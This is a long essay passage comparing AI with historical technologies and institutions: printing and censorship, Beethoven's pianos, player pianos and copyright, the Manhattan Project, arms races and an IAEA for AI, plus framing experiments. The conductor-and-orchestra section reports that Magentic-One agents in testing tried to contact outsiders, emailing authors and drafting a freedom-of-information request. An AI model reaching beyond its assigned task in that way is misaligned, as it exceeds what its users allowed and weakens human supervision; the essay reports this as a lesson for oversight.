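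Yet printing was not necessary for religious war. The followers of Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer, fought crusading armies from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg had printed a book. The Thirty Years' War began more than 160 years after Gutenberg started printing, and rivalry between dynasties was a major cause. The press helped Martin Luther's ideas spread too fast for the Church to suppress, but princes also protected him for their own reasons. The parallel is a useful warning that a technology can spread knowledge and still make politics more violent for generations, but we can't use it to estimate how likely this is with AI.

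Rome issued its first general index of forbidden books in 1559. Catholic censorship did not stop the Reformation, but Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix estimated that it substantially reduced the output of Italian scholars, and that about half of the loss occurred because talented people moved to safer subjects. In 1998, James Dewar of the RAND Corporation drew on such history to argue that governments should leave the internet unregulated.

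For AI, this history counts most against rules on which opinions a model may express. It is much less relevant to a rule that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A book could teach dangerous things, but it couldn't answer questions, correct the reader's mistakes or carry out a plan. Control may also be more practical today, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, whereas printers were at work in more than 200 towns by 1500.

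England's control of the press supports Koopman better than the Medici example does. In 1557 the crown gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly of printing. In return, its members searched for illegal presses, which were usually run by their competitors. The government got censorship and the guild got protection from competition, so both had reasons to keep the arrangement. It lasted, with interruptions, until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. An AI safety regime could also end up protecting the leading companies from competition if they helped decide who else may build advanced models. This would be less likely if the inspectors had no stake in those companies and rejected applicants could appeal.

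## What can the history of classical music say about AI?

The comparisons with steam, printing and the Renaissance concern whole societies. Dean Ball's essay *Measure Up*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, instead compares AI with one musician's tools, the pianos that Beethoven played.

Ball published the essay in the last days of 2024. He dates it to "late 2024" in *Measure Up (Re-posted)* (2026), and it mentions o3, a model OpenAI announced on 20 December. In 2025 he worked at the White House on the AI Action Plan, which came out in July. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), he announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that shapes the company's policy on issues such as catastrophic risk, jobs and relations with governments. Ball recommends no policy in the essay, though he assured new readers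 that it was "very much about AI and AI policy".

In Ball's telling, people in the early 1790s talked and played cards while somebody played a piano sonata. Then makers began to build stronger and more responsive pianos. Beethoven pushed each new instrument to its limit, and audiences fell silent because they were hearing a new kind of art. The comparison with AI works like this:

| Pianos around 1800 (source) | AI (target) |
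|---|---|
| Rival makers keep improving the piano. | Rival developers keep improving their models. |
| A better piano responds to finer differences in touch. | A better model responds to harder and more detailed questions. |
| Beethoven plays what earlier pianos could not. | Skilled users do work that earlier software could not. |
| He breaks strings, which shows where the piano is still weak. | Users find tasks at which the model fails. |
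| A new kind of art appears. | Intellectual work of far greater complexity and ambition will appear. |

The broken strings explain the title. A reply beneath the essay on Hyperdimensional, apparently Ball's, confirms that he had "evals" in mind, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do. The comparison partly works, since a piano maker learns what to strengthen from a snapped string, much as a developer learns what to work on from a failed test. But users may go past a model's limits without noticing, because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, while everyone in the room hears a string snap.

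### Which piano for which sonata?

Pianos changed a great deal in Beethoven's lifetime. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes how makers went from two strings per note to three, added bracing and produced a louder instrument. But many of these improvements came after the music that Ball attributes to them.

| Beethoven's piano | Range | Sonatas from those years |
|---|---|---|
| Viennese pianos of the 1790s | Usually five octaves | *Pathétique* (1799), "Moonlight" (1801) |
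| Érard, from Paris, October 1803 | Five and a half octaves | "Waldstein" (1804), "Appassionata" (1806) |
| Broadwood, from London, late May 1818 | Six octaves, reaching lower but not as high as Viennese six-octave pianos | Finale of the "Hammerklavier" (1818), the last three sonatas (1820–22) |
| Graf, from Vienna, on loan in 1825 | Wider than the Broadwood's | None |

According to *Beethoven and the Evolving Piano* (2023), five octaves were still the norm when Beethoven's career began, so he wrote the *Pathétique* and the "Moonlight" for much the same keyboard as Mozart had used. Viennese makers replaced knee levers with pedals only after 1805, so the improved pedals in Ball's account can't have inspired the "Moonlight" either.

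Ball also writes that iron reinforcement allowed louder and longer playing. Benjamin Vogel, in *The Piano of the First Half of the Nineteenth Century*, dates the spread of iron much later. Small metal braces appeared in English-style pianos at the end of the eighteenth century, but Broadwood first used iron tension bars in 1808, and only for the high notes. Viennese makers patented metal framing in the 1830s, after Beethoven's death. Alpheus Babcock of Boston patented a one-piece iron frame for square pianos in 1825, and nobody patented one for a grand until 1843. Conrad Graf gave his 1826 grand more string tension without metal reinforcement, according to Finchcocks' *Grand piano by Conrad Graf, Vienna, 1826*.

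Ball connects all this with the Industrial Revolution through machine tools and mechanised woodworking. But Vogel reports that workers still made pianos by hand, even in England, and that production changed only minimally in the first half of the century. Viennese actions (the mechanisms that throw the hammers at the strings) also became worse at repeating notes quickly as they grew bigger and heavier. Érard patented the best solution in 1821, when Beethoven had almost finished writing sonatas.

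The essay opens with Beethoven's letter thanking Thomas Broadwood for a piano, which he promises to treat as an altar to Apollo. Beghin (2017), in *Beethoven's Broadwood, Stein's Hearing Machine, and a Trilogy of Sonatas*, points out that Beethoven wrote it on 3 February 1818, nearly four months before the piano arrived, and that such language was normal in a thank-you letter. The letter is therefore not evidence of how the piano affected his music.

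A reader of the newsletter objected to another detail, Ball's suggestion that the massive opening chord of the *Pathétique* might have broken pianos made five years earlier. The reader wrote that it is an ordinary C minor chord and not especially loud, though some of the sonata's sudden accents might have been hard to play on older pianos. Ball apparently replied, "Maybe! I think it depends on the fortepiano." The reader seems to be right about the chord. Beethoven marked it loud and then immediately soft, which suits early pianos because their sound dies away quickly.

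Beethoven did break strings. The composer Anton Reicha recalled turning pages for him at a court performance and spending most of the time pulling snapped strings out of the piano. But Beethoven was playing a Mozart concerto, so the strings broke because he played so hard, not because the music was too advanced for the instrument.

### Did better pianos create the new style?

Ball says that Beethoven's ideas came from his own mind but would have been "unthinkable without a superior instrument". Beethoven's 1803 Érard piano provides some of the best evidence for this. He began to use a wider range of notes around the time it arrived, and *Creating Tone*, a thesis on his piano writing from 1800 to 1810, connects the Érard's design with his use of tremolo, different registers and several pedals. According to the Orpheus Instituut's *Beethoven and his 1803 Erard*, a visitor reported that Beethoven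 was so enchanted with the piano that he thought Viennese ones "rubbish by comparison".

The Broadwood's influence is even clearer. Beghin found that Beethoven wrote the first three movements of the "Hammerklavier" for a Viennese piano with six octaves. The finale's range matches the Broadwood's, from its lowest note to its highest. Almost everything he wrote for piano afterwards also fits the Broadwood's keyboard. The exception is one high note in his last sonata, for which he supplied an alternative in the manuscript.

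But these cases show that Beethoven adapted to the piano in front of him, which is much less than Ball claims. The Broadwood was in one respect a step backwards, since it lacked the high notes he had just been using. Only the last movement of the "Hammerklavier" is playable on that piano, though people long thought of the work as the great Broadwood sonata. *The 1803 Érard grand piano* (2010) reports that the Érard also disappointed him within a few years. In a chapter of *Beethoven and the Piano*, Martin Skamletz presents the wider range of the "Waldstein" as a development of what Beethoven had tried in his early chamber music.

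There is also evidence that demand came first. In 1809 the composer Johann Friedrich Reichardt reported that the Viennese maker Streicher had given his pianos a firmer touch at Beethoven's request. The modern piano builder Chris Maene told Pianist's *Beethoven* that Beethoven's style helped advance piano design, but that improvements to the piano did not coincide with his most inspired works.

Ball's own essay may contain the best argument against him. He notes that Beethoven's string quartets made similar leaps every few years in expressiveness, complexity and ambition. Violins and cellos changed much less than pianos in that period. If his music developed just as quickly for instruments that stayed nearly the same, better pianos can't have been the main reason it developed.

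The silence of audiences has other explanations too. *Synths and Sensibility* (Cohen, 2024) draws on James Johnson's history of Parisian audiences, who became quiet between 1750 and 1850. New halls, larger orchestras and Romantic ideas about music all contributed. Piano sonatas probably mattered little, because in Beethoven's Vienna people mostly heard them in private houses.

So the history supports a weaker version of Ball's comparison, in which instrument makers and players influence each other and neither leads for long. That version still applies to AI, since developers learn from what demanding users try to do, but it gives less reason to expect that a better model will produce a Beethoven.

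### A piano that composes

The main difference between a piano and AI is that a piano does not compose or act. Ball acknowledged this in the original essay, where he wrote that the language model is "still an instrument, but it is a strange one". When he republished the essay in early 2026, he asked whether machine intelligence was more like the piano or "more like Beethoven himself", and said he had been worried about whether humans would keep control of these tools.

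AI already composes music on a large scale. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. That number has nearly tripled in about a year, from 30,000 in September 2025 (TechCentral.ie, *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads*, 2026). Deezer identifies these tracks with its own detection tool, which it also licenses to others, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

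People hardly listen to most of this music. AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that somebody faked the plays to collect royalties. If the same fraud rate held in 2026, genuine plays of AI music could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Still, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. This is consistent with AI music's small share of streams, since a playlist can have hundreds of songs and one AI track is enough to count. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

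Listeners also find AI music hard to recognise. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one by humans. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by flipping a coin for each song. The 3% pass rate suggests that something about these songs misled people, and three songs are too few to generalise from.

Someone who asks a model for a sad ballad and uploads the result is less like Beethoven than like Count Razumovsky, the Russian ambassador in Vienna, who commissioned three string quartets from him and apparently asked for Russian tunes in them. Beethoven included some, but nobody thinks Razumovsky composed the quartets. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office similarly concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current AI systems enough control over the output to make them its authors.

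Defenders of Ball's comparison can answer that a strange tool still needs a skilled player. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Symphony Orchestra*, the composer Robert Laidlow (2024) explains how he wrote part of an orchestral piece with MuseNet, an OpenAI model that continues a passage of music in a chosen style. He gave it a few bars to continue in the style of Mozart. It produced many continuations, and he kept the bizarre ones that introduced unexpected melodies or repeated a phrase over and over. He then either wrote the next few bars himself or fed the continuation back into the model. He reasonably regards the selection as a creative act.

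Cohen makes the same argument about Auto-Tune. Its inventor, Andy Hildebrand, wanted to correct singers' pitch without anyone noticing. Musicians discovered that setting the software's speed to zero made a voice jump unnaturally from note to note, and built a new style of pop on the effect.

These examples show that skilled people can do original things with such tools, but each example depends on the tool leaving the important choices to a person. Laidlow did the choosing because MuseNet couldn't identify which of its continuations were interesting. In the essay, Ball wondered what would happen if a machine had good taste and could weigh its options, recognise its mistakes and decide what to do next. Such a machine would take over much of Laidlow's work. Beethoven also complained about a tool that did too much, writing to Streicher in 1796 that one of Streicher's pianos was "too good for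 me" because it took away his freedom to create his own tone.

The comparison matters for policy because we hold pianists, not piano makers, responsible for what they play. Ball similarly praised his laptop, saying it "never tried to stop me or slow me down". If AI is this kind of instrument, it makes sense to regulate how people use it rather than regulate its makers. That conclusion is much harder to defend for an agent that chooses its own steps without supervision. Unlike piano makers, AI developers also already train their products to refuse some requests.

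AI developers are also much more powerful than piano makers. Vogel writes that a few hundred workshops made pianos in the Viennese style, and Broadwood, the leading English firm, made about 1,500 pianos a year in the 1820s, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Grand Piano*. Makers competed for Beethoven's approval. Broadwood gave him a piano, and in *Beethoven's Érard Piano*, Adelson argues from the firm's ledgers that Érard did too, though an earlier study of the ledgers concluded that Beethoven had ordered the piano and perhaps never paid. Makers had no control over a piano after it was delivered.

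By 2026 Ball was using a different comparison. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called AI companies a new centre of political and economic power and likened them to the birth of modern finance in Britain and the Dutch Republic. He also complained that Fable, an Anthropic model, was temporarily withdrawn after the government imposed export controls. "Your AI literally became dumber in the last week," he said of its users. Unlike Beethoven's Broadwood piano, Fable could be withdrawn remotely from people already using it.

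### Sousa, the player piano and the law

A century after Beethoven's first sonatas, some pianos could play by themselves. A player piano draws air through holes in a moving roll of paper, and each hole triggers a particular note. Americans owned roughly 70,000 player pianos in 1902, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year.

John Philip Sousa, the bandleader who wrote "The Stars and Stripes Forever", attacked player pianos and phonographs in a 1906 magazine article, "The Menace of Mechanical Music". He argued that people would stop learning to sing and play once a machine could do it for them. "We will not have a vocal cord left," he told a congressional committee that year. He also objected that manufacturers were using his music without paying him.

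The question of payment reached the Supreme Court in *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908). The Apollo Company had sold piano rolls of two popular songs without the publisher's permission. The Court decided that a roll was not a copy of a song, because people could not read it as they read sheet music. It treated the roll as part of a machine. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes went along with the decision but thought that anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds of a piece should count as a copy, and that Congress should change the law if necessary.

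In 1909 Congress gave composers the right to control mechanical reproduction of their music. It worried that the Aeolian Company, which had signed exclusive deals with many publishers, might monopolise the piano-roll business, so it added a compulsory licence. Once a composer had allowed one company to make a roll or recording of a piece, any other company could make one too by paying two cents a copy. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time American prices had risen more than sixfold.

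AI has revived both parts of this story. One is the question of whether something can be a copy if no person can read it. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because the model does not store them. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, since users could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts. Both were first-instance rulings, and they involved different laws and evidence, but the judges faced much the same question as the US Supreme Court in 1908.

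The other is whether governments should impose a licence. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access in return for compulsory royalties. As in 1909, the owners would get paid but could not refuse. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, thought in May 2025 that government intervention would be premature and that voluntary licensing should be allowed to develop first.

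The principle behind the 1909 licence applies to AI better than its details do. A roll contained one song, so it was easy to work out who should get the two cents. A model learns from millions of works, and usually nobody can say how much any one work contributed to a particular answer. A government could charge developers a share of their revenue instead, but would still have to decide how to divide the money. It should also avoid Congress's mistake of fixing a payment in cents and leaving it unchanged for nearly seventy years.

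The 1909 law did nothing about Sousa's other complaint, because a royalty for composers doesn't give anyone a reason to practise the piano. Many people have the same worry about AI. Wendel reports that 67% of respondents to Deezer's November survey thought it could lead to a loss of creativity in making music. Sousa's prediction is difficult to check, because the player piano soon lost its market to radio and better phonographs, which also changed musical life. He was plainly wrong that nobody would sing. He also didn't foresee that a composer might want to write specifically for the machine. From the late 1940s, Conlon Nancarrow punched rolls by hand to produce rhythms too complicated for any pianist.

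### Conductors, orchestras and AI agents

The Cognitive Revolution reports that Ball has also described Mozart's Symphony No. 39 as what capitalism sounds like, with rockets landing in synchrony and computer chips humming. But Mozart decided every note of that symphony in advance, so the comparison, taken literally, would be an argument for central planning, which Ball certainly doesn't intend. In *Measure Up*, he had admired the "uncoordinated work" of the many people who made Beethoven's pianos possible, which is a better description of a market.

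AI companies use a related metaphor for systems in which several agents work together. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building Effective Agents* describes an "orchestrator" that divides a task, gives the parts to "workers" and combines their results. Microsoft researchers used the same name for the lead agent in Magentic-One, a system they released that year. In both designs the orchestrator is itself an AI model, though the word may suggest a human conductor.

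A conductor also works from a score that someone else has finished. The score coordinates much of the playing, which is why the Orpheus Chamber Orchestra in New York can perform without a conductor. In Anthropic's design, the orchestrator has no finished score and decides on the subtasks after it receives the job. Magentic-One's lead agent writes a plan, checks progress against it and changes it when the work stalls. The model therefore composes as well as conducts, and the person who asked for the work is again a patron, like Razumovsky.

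This makes supervision harder than the metaphor suggests. A conductor knows what the players should be doing and hears a wrong note immediately. Someone supervising a group of agents may not know the current plan and can't read everything they write. While testing Magentic-One, the Microsoft researchers found that its agents sometimes tried to get help from outsiders, for example by emailing a textbook's authors or, in one case, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. None of these attempts succeeded, either because the agents lacked the necessary accounts and tools or because a person was watching and stopped them.

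## What follows from comparing AI with the atomic bomb?

In debates about security, people most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this analogy has won out over more than fifty others. But people who use it may be thinking of very different parts of nuclear history.

In the Manhattan Project, the US government spent about $2 billion during the Second World War to build an atomic bomb as fast as it could. In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union each built more weapons because the other did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

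| Comparison | What it implies about AI | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The goal is within reach if the state concentrates money and talent on it. | Fund a national programme and guard its results. |
| Arms race | Rivals fear what the other would do with a lead. | Get ahead, deter the rival or negotiate limits. |
| IAEA | Dangerous work needs things that outsiders can find and measure. | Send inspectors to developers and report violations. |

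These policies can conflict, since inspectors would be looking for secret national programmes. Even so, speakers often conflate the comparisons. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### Two new Manhattan Projects

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes the most literal use of the comparison. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others.

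The rating is the part of the commission's recommendation that most resembles the Manhattan Project. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority for scarce supplies. The contracts resemble it less. DuPont and other companies ran the wartime plants, but the government owned the plants and everything they produced, whereas the recommendation leaves open who would own the AI.

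President Trump made a more limited comparison in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 24 November 2025 that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime project, would build a computing platform for science. Researchers and companies would use the platform to train scientific models on government data, and AI agents would test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least twenty problems, in fields such as fusion and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

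The Genesis Mission has many goals, and none of them is a weapon. It also lacks a crash programme's budget. Scientific American pointed out that the order sets no budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that administration members also compared it with the Apollo programme. That comparison fits a little better because Apollo was civilian and public, but it too had a single goal.

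A state AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might change less than the comparison suggests. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of American output, and the same share would be roughly $125 billion a year today. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. The physicists of 1942 needed state money to build anything, but AI companies already have private funding, so a state programme would need some other justification, perhaps better security or control over what companies build.

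The history of the Manhattan Project can also support a slower policy. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says the project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding. A legislator who accepted that reading would probably fund universities before a crash programme.

### What kind of race?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that most scholars doubt that competition over AI as a whole is an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, and some advances, such as a rival's better medical software, threaten nobody. Military uses of AI could still produce an arms race.

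If the comparison does hold, it supports both trying to win and agreeing to stop, and the choice depends partly on how dangerous winning would be. Suppose two countries both hold back from building extremely powerful AI, and each values that outcome at 5 points. A country that builds it alone gains 10 points if all goes well, but with probability p it loses control of the AI and 100 points. Building alone is then worth:

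10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is more than 5 only if p is below about 4.5%. Below that level, each country is tempted to build even when the other holds back, so an agreement needs strict enforcement. Above it, a country will want to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so the main difficulty is trust. The figures are only an illustration, but they show how two advisers who agree about China can disagree about policy because they disagree about p. The early nuclear powers had to fear accidents, but not that a bomb would pursue its own aims.

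Hatz describes further strategies that researchers have taken from the arms race. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power threatens to attack its rival's AI infrastructure to deter it from rushing to build superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that safety work can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also found that a race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, which is a reason to doubt that a narrow lead makes anyone safe.

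A country can also enter an arms race against a rival that isn't competing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942. American investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because of it. A government that invokes the arms race therefore needs to find out what its rival is doing, and keep checking after its own programme has begun.

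### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They wanted an international authority to inspect every project above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment.

Similar ideas were prominent at the United Nations in September 2026. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) appeared the week before world leaders met. Days later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) reported that the United States did not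 join them and that the call echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body.

The real IAEA has less power than these proposals might suggest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested weapons keep them. If the agency catches a violator, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, where each of those five has a veto.

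A faithful copy of this system would exempt the countries that already lead in AI, above all the United States and China. OpenAI's leaders wanted to cover every project above the threshold, which is closer to the Baruch Plan. The United States presented that plan to the UN in 1946. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the rejection to the Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China might believe the same of a plan to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead, that it would cement American dominance.

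### Chips, weights and uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely on a scarce material that they can measure. They keep accounts of it much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg. If inspectors find 88 kg, they want to know what happened to the other 2 kg, since the IAEA assumes about 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

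Advanced AI chips suit this method fairly well. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Their supply is therefore more concentrated than that of uranium, which many countries mine. But chips emit no radiation, and smugglers can hide them in ordinary shipments of electronics. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train its V3 model that year.

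Accounting for stock can reveal a theft of plutonium but not of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because copying them leaves the owner's stock unchanged. DeepSeek published V3's weights as a download of about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Makrehchi makes this contrast with fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. Controls on chips can't recover a stolen model, but they can limit how widely people use it, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of hardware.

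Large data centres are at least as easy to find as nuclear plants. Some use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. It is harder to find out what the computers are doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of how it trained the model. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development.

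Nuclear inspection has had serious failures too. Iraq hid a large enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though IAEA inspectors had been visiting its declared sites. An AI agency that could inspect only the data centres companies chose to declare would have the same weakness.

AI is hard to compare with a bomb because a bomb has only a destructive use. Nuclear technology as a whole is more like AI, because uranium can fuel a power station or a weapon. But inspectors can distinguish the two uses by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. No measurement of an AI model separates safe uses from dangerous ones as clearly.

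Regulators have used computing power as a substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep finding more efficient methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it halves six times in four years, so a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.6 × 10²³, or 1/64 of the threshold. Weapons designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but the reduction has been much smaller than that.

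AI also does harm in different ways from a bomb. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, compares AI with nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. Gibbons quotes two experts who say nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to releasing a powerful model to the public. A released model may cause harm later, through people its developer doesn't know. That is a reason to test models before release, which has no equivalent in the Manhattan Project.

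The comparison is weakest on state ownership. From 1946, American law gave the government ownership of all fissile material and the plants that produced it, so the government could order production to stop. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI in this way, and that they would have to buy the technology, regulate it or take it over. But there is also a nuclear precedent for private development, because American companies have been able to own reactors under government licence since 1954. Hatz found that researchers who compare AI with this kind of regulation are fairly optimistic. They suggest that developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit before going ahead, as nuclear operators do.

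### Tooze's case against familiar stories

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that people who are uncertain about the present look for a historical story, usually one with a reassuring end. In these stories, fascism lost, the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race, and the West won the Cold War. People rarely mention the ending, which Tooze thinks makes the story more consoling. He observes that they talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima. He concedes that such stories may help to rally allies, but says they also lead people to underestimate how dangerous and new their situation is.

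In a Financial Times column, Tooze argues that AI is new mainly in who pays for it. The newspaper Al Bayan published the column in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026). American nuclear weapons cost about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Contractors received much of this money, but the Manhattan Project was still a model of state-directed industrial policy. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and its developers increasingly depend on Wall Street. In his newsletter, Tooze adds a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that wants to slow AI down may therefore also have to deal with a financial crisis.

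The claim that nuclear history consoles people is only partly right. Many people use it to frighten. In 2023, for example, hundreds of AI researchers and executives listed AI alongside nuclear war as an extinction risk. The nuclear arms race hasn't ended either, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Experiments can test whether a particular comparison calms or alarms people, and researchers have begun to do this with the language of a race.

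The strongest reply to Tooze is that people who give up explicit comparisons will go on using unstated ones. An official who never mentions the Cold War can still talk about "proliferation" and "winning", and colleagues have less reason to question a comparison that nobody has stated. Tooze needs comparisons too. He shows that AI is new by setting it beside the Manhattan Project, and the fear that stopping AI would crash the market draws on past crashes. He even describes the present as *Dr. Strangelove* combined with *Wall Street* and *The Big Short*. An essay on the history site Bunk makes the general point that whether we use analogies matters less than whether the ones we choose serve ethical ends.

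According to *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026), the historian Ernest May criticised American leaders who saw another Hitler in Ho Chi Minh, but he thought an analogy could responsibly "point out criteria for a choice". Hatz similarly finds that differences between cases can be informative, since learning why an IAEA for AI would fail helps in designing something else. Tooze might accept much of this, since he calls discussions of historical parallels often fruitful and allows that the present may be a new mixture of old stories.

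His complaint is most useful as a reason to ask which later events a speaker has left out. The Genesis order cites victory in the Second World War and the laboratories that followed. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the brief American nuclear monopoly among the lessons officials draw on for superintelligence. That monopoly lasted just over four years, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on an American design its spies had obtained from Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, AI developers' key ideas would leak and their rivals would stay close behind. Anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for AI should therefore expect a short lead, and can't count on it to provide time for safety work that developers have put off.

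## Do these comparisons change public opinion?

Tooze fears that familiar historical stories console people, while others use the nuclear comparison to alarm them. Both assume that a comparison can change how people see AI. Psychologists call this a framing effect, which occurs when describing the same facts differently changes people's judgement. The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime.

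### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and the rest that it was a "virus infecting" it, but both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and social reform, such as better schools. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

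The students' answers matched what people would do about a real beast or virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked 28 other people how they would deal with each. They wanted to hunt down the beast and then kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus, stop its spread and teach people better hygiene. So the students seem to have carried relations over from source to target, much as Gentner described. Only 3% of the students picked out the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and the great majority pointed to the statistics.

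In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the two versions differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large (71% against 54%). But it disappeared when people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor. When the metaphor was in the opening sentence, 40% of beast readers and 22% of virus readers picked the police or the prisons as the part of Addison's problem to investigate. The metaphor made no difference when it was in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use an early metaphor to interpret whatever comes next. For example, the report's statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" could describe an animal attack or an infection.

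They also reported that the metaphors moved people's answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans and other Americans differed by only 8 or 9. If effects that large were typical, whoever chose the comparison for AI would have a lot of power over AI policy.

### A failed replication and a reply

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky let people choose from a list of policies and still found an effect. One version of the list had five options: street patrols, longer prison sentences, education, jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch with community outreach.

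Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up the five-option version with one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a plain version of the text, "Crime is a problem", and versions without the supporting metaphors about weakened defences. In two experiments, people also ranked the policies before reading.

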